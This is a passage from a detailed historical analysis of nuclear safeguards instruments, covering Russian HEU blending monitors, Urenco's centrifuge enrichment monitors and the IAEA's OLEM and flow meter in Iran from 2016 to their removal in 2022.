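That second disagreement may explain why Russia worried about such a narrow set of readings. The flow monitor's specifications allowed an error of 20%, so a mismatch was likely eventually even if the plant had blended all the material it declared. The United States had also refused a cylinder of LEU in October 1997, so Minatom knew that American officials were willing to reject material. Limiting what an instrument measures protects secrets, but it doesn't protect an honest host from false alarms. Without an agreed way to handle discrepancies, a badly calibrated detector could have led to an accusation of cheating or another refused shipment.

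The two governments also disagreed over what Russia had promised. In September 1998, a Minatom official told GAO that Novouralsk was a pilot test and that there were no specific plans for the other two blending plants. The Department of Energy replied that in October 1996 Russia had granted the right to install the equipment at Novouralsk, at Zelenogorsk and at any future blending plant. American engineers had expected more than a pilot; March-Leuba, Uckan and colleagues (1998) wrote that the system would go into at least two Russian plants.

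GAO's account of the earlier agreement supports the American position. But a department official expected Minatom to demand revised annexes before it allowed the equipment into either of the other plants, so the United States would have to negotiate again at each one despite the 1996 promise. Calling Novouralsk a pilot also gave Minatom time to see how the first system worked.

### Zelenogorsk and Seversk

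American officials had hoped to install the second system, at Zelenogorsk, by the end of September 1999. That July the equipment was packed and they were waiting for Russian permission to ship it. The 32 crates did not leave Oak Ridge until December 2001.

The process moved faster after that. American and Russian staff checked the contents of the crates together in late February 2002, and Minatom carried out a 30-day security inspection. In March, a Russian delegation trained at Oak Ridge. A Russian commission approved the installed system in February 2003.

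Form BP-1, which Uckan and colleagues list among the training topics, is the best clue to how the data dispute ended. Its inclusion means that by March 2002 the two sides had a procedure for taking readings out of the plant. Neither the Oak Ridge report nor Timbie's history gives the terms, such as how much detail the Americans could take or what would happen if the readings didn't match the plant's records. The arrangement seems to have worked, because Uckan and colleagues wrote in 2005 that the systems at Novouralsk and Zelenogorsk were successfully providing data to the United States.

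The United States also got its way on the question of the pilot, since Minatom let the second system in and its successor, Rosatom, accepted a third. Neither Timbie nor Pavlov and Rybachenkov explain the change. By the time the second system was shipped to Zelenogorsk, the first had been in place for almost three years, so Russian officials could judge from experience whether it caused trouble. The deal's worst payment dispute had also ended in March 1999. Either could have made Minatom more willing, but there is no direct evidence that either did.

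A Russian delegation trained at Oak Ridge in May 2004, and 37 crates of equipment left for Russia in June. After a joint inventory in September and the same 30-day security inspection, this time by Rosatom, the equipment was installed at Seversk in October.

Oak Ridge's reports do not describe what the security inspectors looked for. A hidden transmitter or an extra sensor would have been an obvious worry, because the cabinets contained foreign computers and would stand for years inside a closed nuclear city. The inspection was also a risk for the Americans, because the Russians had their instruments for a month. The Americans calibrated the system afterwards, starting with measurements on empty pipes, which would have exposed at least crude interference with the detectors.

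| Plant | Russian staff trained in the US | Installation | Acceptance | Months from training to acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novouralsk | June 1998 | January 1999 | February 1999 | 8 |
| Zelenogorsk | March 2002 | February 2003 | February 2003 | 11 |
| Seversk | May 2004 | October 2004 | February 2005 | 9 |

Each system was operating within a year after Russian staff went to the United States for training. The long waits came earlier, while the governments were negotiating permission.

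### The review of plant records

Minatom also controlled the paper records that left the plants by reviewing the accounting forms for classified information. The proprietary forms stayed at the plants. Copying figures from them by hand gave the Americans the numbers they needed without the rest of the document, but occasionally introduced errors.

Each visiting team made an inventory of the forms, so if Minatom had held one back, analysts could have seen that it was missing and told the next team to ask about it. But with six visits a year and up to two months allowed for each release, one team might leave for Russia before the previous team's forms had arrived. A question about a form could easily go unanswered for two months or more. The delay did little harm to a twenty-year program, and it gave Russia a chance to catch mistakes before a document left the country.

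### Why Russia agreed

Russia wanted the deal mainly for the money, as Pavlov and Rybachenkov openly acknowledge in their Russian account. They put total revenue at up to $17 billion, about $13 billion of which went straight to the treasury. In 1999, the year after Russia's financial crisis, the deal supplied almost 3% of federal revenue. Pavlov and Rybachenkov conclude that countries can overcome their differences "if political interest is accompanied by economic benefit".

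American trade law made the monitors commercially valuable, because they helped prove that Russia's fuel came from weapons HEU and so helped keep the US market open. Prohibitive duties had shut Russian uranium out of the United States in 1992. An agreement that October reopened the market, but it allowed unlimited imports of enrichment services only if they came from weapons HEU. Russia badly wanted to sell. In Columbia University's *Interview with Fletcher Newton* (2026), the American uranium executive, who later worked for Tenex's US company, recalls that the Soviets, and later the Russians, "were trying to sell everything they could" at good discounts.

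But Russia did not treat the monitors simply as something to trade for cash. It halted deliveries through much of 1997 and again from August 1998 to March 1999, largely because it could not get paid for the natural uranium in the LEU, about a third of the fuel's value. If Minatom had wanted to use the monitors as leverage, the second halt was the time to do it. Instead, the approvals at Novouralsk went ahead, and the equipment was installed on the pipes in January 1999, while deliveries were still suspended.

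Russia accepted monitors on its gas pipes more readily than access that might reveal weapon designs, because the monitors took only limited measurements. The October 1996 list included both the BDMS and the right to watch workers cut up weapon components. The same $100 million covered both, so Minatom had the same financial interest in each. By the summer of 1999, the BDMS was on the pipes at Novouralsk, but the Americans were still negotiating over access to the cutting because the shapes of the components were secret. When the US energy secretary asked in 1998 for more access to the dismantling of warheads, Minatom officials told GAO that this belonged in other arms control agreements.

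An instrument can also replace something the host likes less. At Novouralsk, GAO expected the BDMS to end the random sampling of gas. American teams made well over a hundred more visits between 1999 and 2005, so Pavlov and Rybachenkov exaggerate when they write that the monitoring system eliminated the need for regular visits by inspectors. But their claim suggests that some Russian officials saw the equipment as a way to have fewer foreigners in their plants.

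Russia could accept the monitors more easily because it controlled the approvals. Russian specialists could study the drawings, inspect the crates and refuse to certify a system they did not trust. These procedures caused delays, and a host that did not want monitors at all could have used the same procedures to keep them out indefinitely. Russia eventually approved all three systems, which suggests that it objected mostly to the terms of monitoring.

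Reciprocity probably mattered to Russia more for status than for information. Pavlov and Rybachenkov never mention Russia's monitoring rights in the United States, but they stress that the deal was a commercial one between partners, unlike the Nunn-Lugar program, in which the United States was the donor and Russia the recipient. Having rights at American plants fits the idea of a partnership, even if Russia rarely used them.

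The two sides had also had time to get used to each other. Columbia University's *Christopher Paine Oral History* traces one channel for discussing the deal to earlier verification experiments by private American groups and Soviet scientists, and its *Frank von Hippel Oral History* also links the deal's origins to contacts between scientists. By March 1999, 55 American monitors had rotated through the Novouralsk office, and Mastal's 1999 paper describes a professional rapport between the monitors and plant staff. These contacts may have made Russian officials less suspicious, but they did not noticeably speed up the monitors' installation or acceptance. Zelenogorsk took longer than Novouralsk to get its monitors, and the time from training to acceptance was about the same at all three plants.

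Russian critics of the deal seem to have cared little about the instruments. At a 1999 hearing in the Duma, Russia's lower house of parliament, nationalists called for withdrawal, arguing that the price was too low and that Russia was giving up part of its strategic stockpile. Rybachenkov, who testified for the Foreign Ministry, answered that Russia would still have about 700 tons of HEU and that its nuclear industry needed the hard currency. The Duma rejected the proposal to withdraw. He mentions no objections to American meters on Russian pipes, but he was defending the deal and describes the critics only briefly.

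Political conditions in Russia were also unusual. A participant in the deal told UxC, a company that analyzes the uranium market, that the disorder of the 1990s had allowed Mikhailov to enter into it. If so, Russia accepted the monitors partly because a minister could act without much interference, and a government with firmer control over its nuclear industry might have refused them or asked for more in return.

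## How commercial secrecy shaped monitoring at centrifuge plants

Minatom earned money by letting monitors in. Commercial operators of centrifuge plants had less to gain, because their governments' nonproliferation commitments required inspections, and every extra instrument added costs and another way for secrets to leak. The first measurements they agreed to on their header pipes therefore showed only whether the gas was below 20% enrichment, though later instruments recorded much more.

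### Why operators resist instruments

Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company, has run centrifuge plants at Capenhurst in England, Almelo in the Netherlands and Gronau in Germany. Its staff described its technology in a paper for the IAEA, *Developments in Safeguards as Applicable to Urenco's Enrichment Plants* (Baker, Dekker and colleagues, 1994). Each fourth-generation centrifuge did about ten times as much separation as a first-generation one, and Urenco designed its machines to run for more than ten years without maintenance. The company published these results but not the designs behind them, which would have saved a competitor years of work.

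In December 2009 Urenco hosted a conference on safeguards in Chester, attended by 77 delegates from 13 countries, including operators of eight centrifuge plants and inspectors from three agencies. *URENCO Conference on GCEP Safeguards, held in December 2009* (Friend), the company's summary, lists the objections that some delegates raised. One was that detailed monitoring of the process could leak centrifuge technology. Another was that if instruments sent data to Vienna automatically, people unknown to the host state might read it. Some delegates also asked how anyone could trust IAEA employees with sensitive information, since they did not need security clearances, while employees of Urenco and the European Commission did.

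Some delegates also complained of unfair competition. About three quarters of the world's enrichment capacity was in plants outside international safeguards, mostly in states with nuclear weapons, so only some operators had to accept inspections. Friend does not report how many delegates held each view.

Operators also feared false alarms. Baker and colleagues warn that a false alarm would take the plant and the inspectors considerable effort to resolve and would cast doubt on what the plant was doing.

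### What the Hexapartite project agreed

An IAEA working group that met in Vienna in June 1972 concentrated on methods for the edge of the plant, because operators would normally keep inspectors out of the cascade area. That left a serious gap, since an operator could rearrange the cascades to make highly enriched uranium out of the inspectors' sight. Governments and inspectorates argued over access for more than a decade (Walker 2017, *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project*).

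The project that settled the argument began in November 1980. Its members were the IAEA, Euratom (the European nuclear inspectorate) and six states with centrifuge technology: Australia, Japan, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany. Urenco's three home governments struggled to agree among themselves, and by late 1981, Walker writes, Britain and West Germany feared that the Dutch would make their own arrangement with the inspectors for Almelo. West Germany and Japan also disputed the American view that safeguards should include a search for undeclared material and activities. The members agreed on practical measures without resolving that dispute.

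A paper that American laboratories prepared for one of the project's working teams shows the negotiators' options. In *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access*, Gordon, Stewart and colleagues (1981) considered 290 combinations of instruments, access rules and inspection goals for a planned centrifuge plant at Portsmouth, Ohio. They cut these to 84 practical combinations and then to ten example strategies. They rated a gamma-ray monitor on the cascade pipes as a primary way to confirm that no HEU was present, but as irrelevant to checking the plant's layout or its stocks of LEU. The ratings for visual inspection were the reverse. A portable flow meter was on the first list of possible tools but not on the shortlist.

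Gordon and colleagues also considered ways to use instruments without letting inspectors into the cascade area. Plant staff could install a sealed monitor that inspectors checked remotely, although nobody had experience with that. Staff could also carry a sealed portable detector around the cascades while the inspector waited outside. Inspectors would need proof of where each measurement was taken, and the laboratories doubted this was feasible.

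In February 1983 the project chose to let inspectors in, under an approach called limited-frequency unannounced access. Visits were limited in number to protect the operator, and unannounced so that an operator would have little time to remove illicit piping. Menzel published the approach that year in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*, which was based on the project's own text.

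*Gamma techniques for IAEA [International Atomic Energy Agency] safeguards*, a 1987 conference paper, gives the clearest statement of what the project agreed about pipes. Inspectors visiting the cascade area were to use a "go/no-go technique" to verify that the product gas was low-enriched uranium (LEU). Engineers later built continuous monitors, using what they had learned from the inspectors' instruments.

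At Urenco's plants, inspectors on these visits compared the piping with drawings and photographs from earlier checks. The pictures stayed at the plant, so the operator did not have to release images of its cascades, and the inspectors' seal showed that nobody had swapped them. At Capenhurst, inspectors also measured the gas with the Cascade Header Enrichment Monitor (CHEM), the instrument with a cooled germanium detector.

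### The Continuous Enrichment Monitor

British engineers at Harwell developed the Continuous Enrichment Monitor (CEMO) for the IAEA, largely with government money. They installed a four-detector prototype on pipes at Capenhurst in 1989, and in July 1992 an eight-detector model began monitoring eight cascades. Each detector counted gamma rays from uranium-235 and measured the gas with an X-ray beam from a cadmium-109 source, much as the BDMS did with a cobalt source.

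Only CEMO's alarm was yes-or-no, although the whole instrument is often described that way. Baker and colleagues wanted CEMO to confirm LEU production "on a go/no go basis", and it raised an alarm reading "LEU not confirmed" if it could not. Its central computer also calculated the amount of uranium-235, the pressure and the enrichment for every pipe, and logged these values along with the background counts. The computer sat in a cabinet up to 100 m from the detectors, which inspectors could seal and visit at any time.

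To be cautious, the computer added three standard deviations to the measured enrichment and checked that the result was below the alarm limit. If the gas measured 4% with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, the computer would test a value of 4.6%. With a limit of 20%, the standard deviation would have to exceed 5.3 points before random error alone set off the alarm. Urenco therefore worried more about false alarms from broken equipment and bad calibration than from ordinary counting error.

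One of the eight detectors was already in place when its cascade first filled with gas. Uranium built up on the pipe wall until its signal was more than twice as strong as the gas's, and the calibration had to change. If such a deposit added only to the uranium-235 count, gas enriched to 4% would appear to be enriched to 12% or more. The yes-or-no answer would still have been "yes", but the logged data let inspectors see that something was wrong and correct it on their next visit.

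A monitor that released only a yes or no would protect several commercial facts. Urenco's customers specify the enrichment they want, so a record of percentages shows what the plant is making and when it switches between orders. The pressure gives a hint about the centrifuges. CEMO also showed when a cascade went off line and for how long, which is a measure of reliability. Urenco put availability at about 99%. The company seems to have tolerated the IAEA having these data. It even published months of readings from one Capenhurst detector and gave the range of operating pressures as about one hundred to several hundred pascals.

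A monitor with a yes-or-no output cannot distinguish between enrichment levels below its limit. In the earlier example, a plant must remove 183 atoms of uranium-238 to get from 3.67% to 90%. It has removed about 155 of them by the time it reaches 19.9%, which is still too low to set off a 20% alarm. Such a monitor suited plants where inspectors worried mainly about HEU, but they could not have used it to enforce a limit of 3.67% or to calculate how much uranium-235 went into each cylinder.

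Urenco assessed CEMO favorably in 1994. The detectors were outside the restricted cascade area and needed no cooling, and the plant had to supply only a little space and reliable power. By 2009 the instruments were on 22 cascade headers in Britain, but many delegates at Chester considered them too expensive and their software hard to use. They were even more critical of CHEM, which inspectors had used for years in Japan and Britain. The British unit had become unreliable and gone out of service in 2008, and many delegates thought the limited information was hardly worth the effort.

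Putting a single monitor on a pipe that collected gas from several cascades could cut costs. Urenco tested this at Almelo, but only for a few days. However, an operator could remove gas before it reached the shared pipe. If one cascade in ten sent its product elsewhere, the enrichment of the remaining gas would not change. Inspectors would need cameras, seals or visits to cover the piping upstream.

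### The trial at Portsmouth

The IAEA also used CHEM at a plant where the host wanted to show that it was destroying HEU. In April 1996 the United States made the existing Portsmouth plant eligible for IAEA inspection and proposed an experiment to verify the dilution of 13.2 tons of surplus HEU. The plant enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, an older method that forces the gas through porous barriers. According to *The “Mailbox” Computer System for the IAEA Verification Experiment on HEU Downblending* (Aronson and Gordon, 2000), the experiment began on December 1, 1997, when about 3.7 tons remained. Blending ended on July 17, 1998, and the inspectors returned from October 5 to 14 to close out their work.

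Portsmouth's blending point was much harder to monitor than the Russian ones. Between 1 and 80 kg of uranium a day arrived through the HEU pipe and joined a stream of about 39,000 kg a day inside the enrichment cascade. The HEU raised that stream's enrichment by only about 1% in relative terms, for example from 3% to 3.03%. Even a perfect CHEM reading could not have reliably shown that the HEU had been diluted in the product. The inspectors aimed only to confirm that HEU was arriving and that LEU was there to dilute it.

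CHEM had trouble doing even that. Inspectors used it only during short-notice visits and locked it in sealed enclosures in between. The plant kept most of the HEU piping at 70 to 85 °C so that the uranium stayed a gas, and the germanium detector could not be clamped to hot metal for long. The operating manual by Close and colleagues recommends wearing leather gloves to remove the enclosures and spending as little time as possible on the hotter pipe. Aronson and Gordon report that CHEM had "only limited success". The IAEA instead took samples from the LEU piping and analyzed them in Vienna, and the results matched the operator's declarations.

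Most of the evidence about the quantity of HEU came from weighing and watching the cylinders that fed the pipe. Scales at nine feed stations sent readings to a sealed IAEA computer every ten seconds, and two cameras recorded images whenever a weight changed suddenly. Inspectors put two seals on each of 30 closed valves so that the gas could follow only one path. Whenever staff connected or disconnected a cylinder, they had to record it in a sealed "mailbox" computer with a disk drive but no keyboard, so they could not change an entry later. When inspectors arrived unannounced, they compared the entries with the scales, the images and the cylinders themselves.

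This arrangement revealed a lot about how the plant handled its cylinders but very little about the enrichment process. Centrifuge operators later showed a similar preference. Most delegates at Chester had no interest in flow meters on pipes because they found them unnecessary or too intrusive, or because scales could do the job more easily. But a scale that reports continuously also measures flow. If a cylinder gains 240 kg in a day, gas is entering it at an average of 2.8 grams per second. The scale does not show the flow from each cascade.

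### How OLEM handles its data

OLEM gives inspectors an actual enrichment percentage and is designed for pipes outside the cascade hall. Smith and Lebrun (2011), in *Design, modeling and viability analysis of an online uranium Enrichment Monitor*, chose the section of header pipe where gas from several cascades comes together at higher pressure. More gas in the pipe means more gamma rays to count. A pipe holds about 50 times as much gas at 40 Torr as it does at 100 pascals.

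OLEM's sealed computer calculates the enrichment on site from gamma-ray, pressure and temperature readings. It sends its analyses over an encrypted network to a remote computer, where an IAEA inspector can retrieve them, according to the US National Nuclear Security Administration's *OLEM* (2016).

OLEM was also meant to work with scales that show how much material enters a cylinder and when. OLEM shows the material's enrichment at that time. If 750 kg of uranium enters at 4.0% and another 750 kg at 4.4%, the cylinder holds 30 + 33 = 63 kg of uranium-235. Inspectors can compare that figure with the operator's declaration, but they could not calculate it from a yes-or-no output.

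| Value | What OLEM needs it for | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment over time | The result itself | The grades a plant makes and when it switches |
| Gamma-ray count rate | Amount of uranium-235 | Gas density, if the enrichment is also known |
| Pressure and temperature | Gas density | Operating conditions, which hint at centrifuge design |

Only the enrichment results clearly leave the plant. NNSA calls the transmitted data "analyses" and does not say whether the pressure and gamma-ray counts are sent too. All the raw readings must at least reach the computer inside the plant, which needs them to calculate the enrichment.

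To keep the pressure secret, the plant would have to withhold the gamma-ray counts as well as the pressure itself. Even then, an analyst could estimate the pressure from the random error in many readings, because the error grows as the pressure falls. With the count rates from Oak Ridge's tests at 46 Torr, a ten-minute reading has an error of about 1.5%. At half the pressure, the gas would give half the signal against the same background, and the error would rise to about 2.5%. Sending only daily averages would make the pressure much harder to estimate, but it would also delay the detection of a sudden change.

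According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, OLEM generally takes the pressure from the operator's instruments. The laboratory adds that operators treat almost everything inside a centrifuge plant as proprietary or sensitive, so the IAEA has to agree with them on how to monitor it. The IAEA would prefer not to depend on their gauges, and *Acoustic Techniques for Density and Mass Flow in Enrichment Plants*, a paper from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, reports that the agency wants a way to measure the density independently from outside the pipe. An operator could then gain nothing by falsifying the pressure signal, and the IAEA would not need to learn anything that OLEM does not already measure.

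### Where OLEM came from

Smith and Lebrun presented their design for OLEM, a monitor intended for centrifuge plants, in 2011. A different monitor, which measured gas density with a cobalt source, was already running at Novouralsk in 1999 as part of the program to blend Russian HEU. NNSA writes that OLEM was originally developed for that program, which is misleading as a description of the instrument. The program did provide experience, because Oak Ridge and its engineer José March-Leuba worked on both monitors, and both monitors counted gamma rays through a pipe wall for long periods with nobody present.

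IAEA staff and their American partners give a different account of OLEM's origin. Ely, Lebrun and colleagues (2014) write in *On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM)* that it used lessons from the design, operation and maintenance of CEMO and CHEM. OLEM closely resembles an idea that delegates at Chester had liked, a modified CEMO on a pipe shared by several cascades. OLEM also does without CEMO's radioactive source.

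CHEM's lessons were mostly about what to avoid, such as detectors that need cooling and measurements that need an inspector. The trial at Portsmouth showed both problems, but Ely and colleagues do not single it out, and inspectors in Japan and Britain had also used CHEM for years.

Los Alamos's Advanced Enrichment Monitor was a more direct forerunner of the method of finding density from a pressure signal. *Field Trial of LANL On-Line Advanced Enrichment Monitor for UF6 GCEP* reports that, in the trial at Capenhurst, the version without an X-ray source was as accurate as the version with one. The presentation also praises the trial's "elegant method for capturing pressure signal". If the source did not improve accuracy, there was little reason to keep one on a plant's pipes, provided that inspectors could trust the pressure signal.

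### Use outside Iran

American laboratories built and tested the OLEM prototypes, and the IAEA turned them into equipment for permanent use. *Enrichment Measurement with the On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM)* (Lebrun, Moeslinger and colleagues, 2016) reports that the agency had installed several units by 2016, while prototype tests continued at centrifuge plants. Neither the paper nor NNSA names a commercial plant that uses OLEM routinely. Outside Iran, the publicly documented uses of OLEM are therefore trials, and CEMO had a longer documented record of regular use in a commercial plant.

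*IAEA, PNNL test new uranium enrichment monitor* (Nuclear News, January 2026) reported that a new sensor from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory would soon be tested at a center in Britain that works with the IAEA. James Ely, who worked on OLEM at the IAEA, leads the team.

China has built its own enrichment monitor, the UEOM-I. In *Continuous measuring the enrichment of the tails in GCEPs*, Liu, Lv and Ying (2016) propose using it to measure how much separation a whole plant can do. Their method applies to plants fed with natural uranium, and combines the flow and enrichment of the product with the enrichment of the tails. One of the three works for the enrichment plant at Lanzhou, and commercial operators elsewhere might resist such a measurement more strongly.

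In Urenco's test at Almelo, the nominal enrichment was 4% for the product and 0.3% for the tails. By the standard formula, each kilogram of such product takes about 5.3 separative work units, the industry's measure of enrichment output. A plant that made 160 tons of it a year would do about 850,000 units of work, the capacity of Urenco's main Capenhurst plant in 1994. Enrichment readings give the work per kilogram but not the total, so an operator who wanted to hide the total would have to keep the flow secret.

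## The enrichment monitor in Iran from 2016 to 2026

For five years Iran let the IAEA read the results of OLEM, the enrichment monitor at Natanz. For the next fifteen months OLEM kept recording but Iran withheld the results, and in June 2022 it had inspectors remove the device. Iran gave the failure of the 2015 nuclear deal as its reason, not anything the monitor had revealed.

### What Iran promised and what it received

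The deal's monitoring terms are in an annex to E3/EU+3 and Iran's *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015). (E3/EU+3 means the six powers and the European Union.) Iran agreed to let the IAEA use "on-line enrichment measurement and electronic seals which communicate their status within nuclear sites" for "15 years or longer". An electronic seal reports whether anyone has opened it, so inspectors do not have to check it in person.

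The text sets few conditions on the enrichment monitor. The recordings were to go to an IAEA workspace at each nuclear site, and any other modern technology needed the agency's approval and had to follow its accepted practice. Iran gained more protection from the general terms. The parties called the monitoring measures voluntary, agreed that the deal set no precedent for any other state, and agreed to keep requests for access to the minimum necessary.

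In return, Iran kept a working enrichment plant and got relief from sanctions. The UN Security Council would end seven resolutions against Iran's nuclear program. The European Union would lift its restrictions on Iranian oil, gas, banking and shipping. The United States would stop applying many of its sanctions, including those on Iran's oil sales and central bank, and would allow sales of passenger aircraft to Iran and imports of Iranian carpets. Most of this relief would take effect once the IAEA verified that Iran had carried out its first commitments.

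Russia was paid for each shipment of fuel throughout the HEU deal. Iran received sanctions relief in return for a whole package of concessions, and one of the other parties could take much of that relief away. President Trump did so in 2018, when he withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal and reimposed American sanctions.

### Five years of readings

The deal led the IAEA to speed up its work on OLEM. It installed the monitor at Natanz before January 16, 2016, the day the deal took effect, to check that enrichment stayed within the 3.67% limit.

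Until then, inspectors had relied on gas samples and environmental samples, which are traces of material that indirectly show what a plant has been enriching. With OLEM running, the IAEA expected to take fewer samples, but its announcement gives no figures. Massimo Aparo, who headed the agency's Iran Task Force, said in the announcement that inspectors would still send some samples to Austria because laboratory results were more precise.

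OLEM was a small part of the monitoring in Iran, which accepted more intrusive measures alongside this narrow meter. Cameras and seals covered stored centrifuges and the workshops that made centrifuge parts, and Iran agreed to accept 130 to 150 designated inspectors. The IAEA Bulletin's *Iran and the IAEA* (2016) puts the extra cost of monitoring the deal at €9.2 million a year. By June 2016, remote systems in Iran were sending the agency almost twice as many images and measurements a day as before 2014.

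The monitor's main test came in July 2019. That May, Iran had announced that it would stop carrying out parts of the deal, citing its rights under two of the deal's own paragraphs. On July 8, the IAEA verified that Iran had begun enriching above 3.67%, according to the agency's quarterly report *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (February 2021). A later report gives the same day as the start of enrichment up to 5%. A sample sent to Austria could not have been analyzed that quickly, so the evidence must have come from OLEM or another on-site measurement. The breach was large enough for OLEM to detect, because 5% is 36% above the limit and the monitor's errors in laboratory tests were mostly within several percent.

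Iran let the agency keep reading OLEM for 19 months after breaking the limit. It was breaking the limit openly to press the United States to lift sanctions, and independent proof of the breach probably added to the pressure. In February 2021 the foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, told Press TV, Iran's state broadcaster, that Iran would return to "full compliance" as soon as the other side did.

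By then, Iran was doing its most worrying enrichment where OLEM did not monitor it. The IAEA's accounts of its equipment mention OLEM only at the main plant at Natanz. Iran resumed enrichment at Fordow, an underground plant, in November 2019 and reached 20% there in January 2021. In April 2021 it began enriching up to 60% at a smaller pilot plant at Natanz. The IAEA tracked these steps through visits and samples, including environmental samples from April 22, 2021, that showed enrichment as high as 63%.

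The location had made sense under the deal, which banned enrichment at Fordow and did not let Iran accumulate enriched uranium from its research. Once Iran ignored those rules, inspectors could use OLEM to confirm only that the main plant was making gas enriched to at most 5%, Iran's least alarming product.

### The flow meter at the heavy water plant

The IAEA had a second narrow meter in Iran, at the heavy water plant at Khondab, near Arak. Heavy water is made with deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen. It lets a reactor run on natural uranium, and such a reactor can produce plutonium for weapons. The deal therefore barred Iran for 15 years from accumulating heavy water and required it to offer any excess for export.

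The agency calls the instrument Flow-rate Unattended Monitoring, or FLUM. Its reports confirm the meter's location but do not describe its design. Adding up a flow meter's readings over time gives a total. If this one measured the plant's output, its readings would have averaged about 2.3 kg an hour at Iran's declared maximum capacity of 20 tons a year. Such readings would show how much the plant was making and when it stopped, but not how the process worked.

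Output alone does not give the size of the stock. In the quarter before February 2021, Iran produced 7.0 tons of heavy water, exported 5.4 tons, used 2.2 tons in research and recovered 4.0 tons by purifying contaminated water. The change in the stock was therefore

7.0 − 5.4 − 2.2 + 4.0 = 3.4 tons,

which matches the increase the IAEA verified, to 131.4 tons. The meter could help only with the first number.

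Inspectors had no good substitute for the meter. The plant held no declared nuclear material, and Iran regarded the meter as going beyond its ordinary safeguards agreement, the treaty-based arrangement under which the IAEA accounts for a state's uranium and plutonium. From February 2021 Iran stopped reporting its heavy water stocks and production. After the meter's removal in 2022, the agency studied commercial satellite images, which can show that a plant is running but not how many tons it makes. It concluded from them that parts of the plant had shut down for maintenance that summer.

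### Recordings that the IAEA could not see

Iran's parliament had passed a law requiring the government to limit inspections in order to get sanctions lifted. On February 15, 2021, Iran told the IAEA that it would stop the deal's "voluntary transparency measures" from February 23. The measures it listed included "use of modern technologies and long term presence of IAEA", which is almost word for word the heading above the deal's terms on enrichment monitors. Iran was thus ending a whole category of commitments, and in the passages the IAEA quotes, it does not complain about OLEM in particular.

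The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, agreed on a compromise with Iran in Tehran on February 21. The cameras, the flow meter and OLEM would keep recording for up to three months, and the data would stay in Iran. Iran's atomic energy organization said in Press TV's *Iran, IAEA reach 'temporary bilateral technical understanding'* (2021) that Iran would hand over the data if the United States and others fully removed the sanctions within three months, and would otherwise "erase them forever".

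The compromise was meant to preserve what inspectors call continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that lets them account for everything a state has made. Murphy (2021) describes the arrangement as "black box-type" in *Explainer-IAEA's monitoring deal with Iran that expires on June 24*. Like an aircraft's flight recorder, the devices would keep a record for someone to examine later.

That was a poor use of OLEM, whose main advantage over sampling was speed. In September 2021 the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that in the worst case Iran could make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in a month (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2021), in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report*). Waiting three weeks for a laboratory result would take most of that month. If somebody had been able to read OLEM's data, it could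 have given a result much sooner for the pipes it monitored.

Inspectors also had to replace the devices' batteries and memory cards at least every three months, so Iran could create gaps in the record by keeping inspectors away. The two sides extended the arrangement by a month, but the extension ran out on June 24, 2021, and the service due by August 24 did not take place. On September 12, Grossi announced that Iran would let inspectors service the equipment within days, though it still would not share the data.

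Recordings that stay with the host can go missing, as happened at a centrifuge workshop in Karaj. In June 2021 sabotage there destroyed one of the IAEA's four cameras and badly damaged another. Inspectors recovered data from three of the cameras and put it under seal without examining it. When Iran handed over the remains of the destroyed camera, the recording unit and storage medium were missing. The agency installed replacement cameras in December, but it could not rule out that Iran had made centrifuge parts there in the meantime.

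Iran does not seem to have carried out its threat to erase the data. In June 2022, the IAEA still described the recordings as stored under seal in Iran. By then they covered more than fifteen months, and the agency had not been able to use them.

### The removal in June 2022

On June 8, 2022, Iran wrote to the IAEA that it wanted the cameras, OLEM and the flow meter removed because they went "beyond Iran's CSA [comprehensive safeguards agreement] commitments". The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022), sent to its board the next day, said that inspectors might still be able to check Iran's declarations against the recordings if they could reinstall the equipment within three to four weeks. After a longer break, they would need much more stringent measures.

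From June 9 to 11, inspectors removed 27 cameras, OLEM and the flow meter, and left everything in storage at the sites under IAEA seals. IAEA reports place only OLEM at Natanz and the flow meter at Khondab, but early news reports confused the two meters. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran is removing 27 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, U.N. says* (2022), Iran said it had shut off two devices that monitored enrichment at Natanz.

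By September 7, more than twelve weeks had passed, and a new quarterly report, also titled *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022), listed what the agency could no longer verify. Inspectors could replace the information from some of the removed devices much more easily than from others.

| Equipment | What it recorded | What inspectors could use instead |
|---|---|---|
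| OLEM at the main Natanz plant | Enrichment of the gas | Regular visits and samples |
| Flow meter at Khondab | Flow of heavy water | Satellite images |
| 27 cameras | Mainly the manufacture, testing and storage of centrifuges and their parts | Iran's own records, if Iran supplied them |

Inspectors still had regular access to all three enrichment plants under the ordinary safeguards agreement, although Iran had ended their right to daily visits on request. Diplomats cited by Murphy said the agency had not needed to visit daily anyway. During their regular visits, inspectors could see which cascades were running and measure enriched uranium once workers had removed it from the process.

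Inspectors could only estimate how much uranium was still inside the pipes and machines. In February 2021, the IAEA had verified a total stock of 2,967.8 kg of enriched uranium. For August 2022, it estimated the stock at 3,940.9 kg, including 55.6 kg enriched up to 60%. OLEM could not have replaced this estimate with a measurement, because it does not measure the amount of uranium.

Losing the cameras did more lasting harm. Rotors and bellows are the spinning parts of a centrifuge, and inspectors who don't know how many a state has made can't tell whether it has enough for a hidden plant. In September 2025 the IAEA (2025) wrote that it had lost continuity of knowledge about centrifuges, rotors, bellows, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, "which it will not be possible to restore", but it did not list enrichment levels at the known plants.

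The IAEA seems never to have been able to use the sealed recordings. They were still in Iran in September 2022, and the agency explained that if it obtained them, it would first have to confirm that they were complete and accurate. It would then compare them with records from Iran covering the period after the removal. Even if both steps succeeded, it expected "considerable challenges" in confirming Iran's stocks of centrifuges and heavy water.

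### The strikes of 2025 and the war of 2026

Iran's stock of uranium enriched up to 60% grew to 440 kg by June 2025, according to the European Union. At 60%, that amount contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the IAEA's planning figure of 25 kg for one bomb.

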